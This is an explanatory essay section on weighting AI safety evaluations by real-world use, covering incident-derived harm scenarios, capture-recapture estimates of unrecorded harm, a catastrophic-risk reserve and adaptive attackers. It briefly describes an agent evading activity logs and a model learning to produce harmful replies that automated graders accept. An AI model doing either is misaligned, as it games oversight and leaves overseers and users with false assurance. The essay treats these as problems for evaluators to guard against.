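Incident records can supply test cases that a random sample would miss. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started with 18 reported cases of severe psychological harm involving chatbots, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. For each case, a language model identified what the chatbot had done and what followed. It then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income, making 2,160 scenarios. Four models took part in the simulated conversations, and an automated judge decided whether each reply made further harm more or less likely.

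The judge rated 37 percent of the replies it graded as making harm more likely. That figure is a poor estimate of the rate in everyday use, because every simulated user was heading into a crisis and the researchers gave each condition and demographic group the same number of scenarios. It is therefore like the 10.7 percent in the example with three kinds of chat. The judge also graded each reply without the conversation that led up to it, so it could have missed replies that were harmful only in context.

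The separate results for each condition and stage of crisis are more useful. A developer could combine them with estimates of how many users reach each stage, making the 18 incidents part of a weighted portfolio. The incidents show which failures deserve a test, but their counts can't supply the weights because they depend heavily on who records what.

### Estimating harm that nobody recorded

To estimate how often failures hurt people, evaluators also have to allow for missing cases. Capture-recapture does this from the overlap between two lists. With n₁ cases in one database, n₂ in another and m in both, the estimated total is

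N = n₁ × n₂ / m

When both databases favour newsworthy cases, as the two main AI incident databases do, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose there are 1,000 harms, half newsworthy and half obscure, and each database records 19 percent of the newsworthy ones and 1 percent of the obscure ones. Each database then holds about 100 cases, with about 18 in common, so the formula gives a total of roughly 550 and misses almost half of the harms.

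Estimating the two halves separately would solve the problem in principle, but each database would hold only about five of the obscure cases. The two databases would probably have none of these in common, so the formula would be undefined. A list from another source, such as a survey of victims, would help more than a third database of news stories. With three lists, statisticians can estimate how strongly each pair is linked, but they still have to assume something about the harms missing from all three.

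Researchers in other fields have extended the method to severity. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates both how many incidents went unreported and how many people died in them. An AI version would need both numbers, because a single incident can have thousands of victims. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to incomplete logs of what AI agents did, so far only with synthetic data. Logs avoid the bias towards newsworthy cases, but an agent that evades one log may also evade the others.

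Sometimes it is right to give no estimate. Mengesha and colleagues abstain when the plausible range covers more than two orders of magnitude, for example from 10 cases to more than 1,000. If a stratum's weight is that uncertain, an evaluator could report its failure rate separately instead of adding it to a total.

### A reserve for catastrophic risks

The most serious objection to field weights is that they leave out disasters that have not happened. If no AI system has ever helped anyone start a pandemic, that harm has a weight of zero and the allocation rule assigns it no tests. A developer who followed the rule would start testing for this danger only after the first disaster. Tests built from real traffic have the same weakness. OpenAI says its method for building them can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and presents it as an addition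 to red teaming.

An evaluator could give such disasters a very large harm weight, but the result would depend almost entirely on a number that nobody can measure. In the example, raising the adversarial weight to 5,000 moves 88 percent of the tests to a stratum that contains only one chat in 1,000. It is better to set aside a separate budget for catastrophic risks and divide it according to expert judgement and severity. The rest of the portfolio can then still measure everyday harm, and anyone can see how much the developer spends on each. The size of the separate budget is still a matter of judgement.

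*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers a basis for dividing the reserve. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, saw one another's anonymous reasoning, and could revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions or rights. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5 percent. If organisations and governments took no extra precautions, the estimate was 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Five stayed above 10 percent even with practical precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

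Saeri and colleagues caution that these numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. They are hard to take literally because the experts gave every risk a chance above 5 percent, even with precautions. If the 24 risks were independent, that would imply a 71 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but the ranking is still probably more useful than the percentages.

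The ranking can't be turned directly into a list of tests. Competition between AI developers came second for severity, but testing a model wouldn't measure it. Dangerous capabilities and help with weapons or cyberattacks rank high and can be tested, so they are the strongest candidates for the reserve. Public benchmarks include few tests of them. In *Bench-2-CoP*, weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and loss of control together made up 2.9 percent of the coverage, although developers and governments also test for these privately.

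The reserve should fund tests for the worst that a capable attacker could achieve, because an average failure rate means little when one success could be a disaster. Some field evidence can still help, such as records of blocked attempts. These are the counterpart of the exploitation attempts that EPSS predicts for software flaws.

Part of the reserve might be better spent on safeguards than on tests. Srivastava and Sah show that a budget is best divided when the last dollar spent on preventing failures reduces expected loss as much as the last dollar spent on containing them. They illustrate their approach with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. They suggest that too much is currently spent on improving models and too little on oversight, but they have no spending data to support this. In their own example, which uses assumed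 figures, better testing cuts the expected loss to $45 million, while better oversight cuts it only to $74 million.

### Privacy, changing use and adaptive attackers

Deriving weights from real traffic requires a person, or at least software, to read private conversations, including those of people in distress. To protect users, OpenAI removes identifying details, uses only chats from people who allow it, and publishes only totals. These precautions also create the gaps in the sample.

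They also leave outside evaluators without the data, though evaluators can replay public chats instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, and the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones. But in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the errors were about 37 times larger for the failures most closely tied to agents than for the rest. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, want developers to check public datasets against their private traffic so that outsiders know how far to trust the public data.

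Any set of weights goes out of date as use changes. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to its instructions for the models may explain some of this. Recent traffic should give better weights than old traffic. An evaluator who keeps the strata separate can update their shares without repeating the tests. If adversarial chats in the example rise from 0.1 to 1 percent of use and ordinary chats fall by the same amount, the failure rate becomes 0.68 percent and the expected harm is 3.4 times as high. Updating the shares alone works only if the failure rates within the strata stay the same, and a new feature such as access to email could change those rates too.

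Attackers may change their methods in response to defences. Suppose 95 percent of attempts use a method that works 1 percent of the time, and the other 5 percent use one that works 20 percent of the time. The weighted success rate is about 2 percent. If attackers learn that the second method works better and all switch to it, the rate rises to 20 percent with no change to the model. Evaluators should therefore report the success rate of the best known attack for a given amount of effort as well as the weighted average. They should also keep a minimum number of tests for every known method, however rare it has become, so that attackers can't exploit a method that evaluators have stopped testing.

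### When tests become targets

When a model's release depends on a test, the developer has a reason to train for that test. Yu and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that leaderboards encourage developers to tune models to benchmarks and neglect real use. Reweighting could make this worse by showing developers which tests matter most. In the example, a developer could raise the score considerably by training the model on the style of the tests for vulnerable users, without helping any real users in distress.

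Drawing new conversations for every round makes the tests harder to memorise, and comparing forecasts with live results can expose a model that does well only in tests. But OpenAI uses the same automated graders before and after release, so a model that had learned to write harmful replies the graders accept would look safe both times. Evaluators therefore also need evidence that doesn't depend on the graders, such as human review of a random sample of conversations or a follow-up survey of users.

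Developers can also game the weights. In the example, a company that had halved adversarial failures would look better with a weight of 5 for vulnerable users, while a rival that had halved failures with those users would look better with 20. If each chose its weights after seeing the results, each could claim to have prevented more harm than the other. Evaluators can prevent this by publishing the weights before they run the tests. They should also publish the failure rate for each stratum, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can apply their own.
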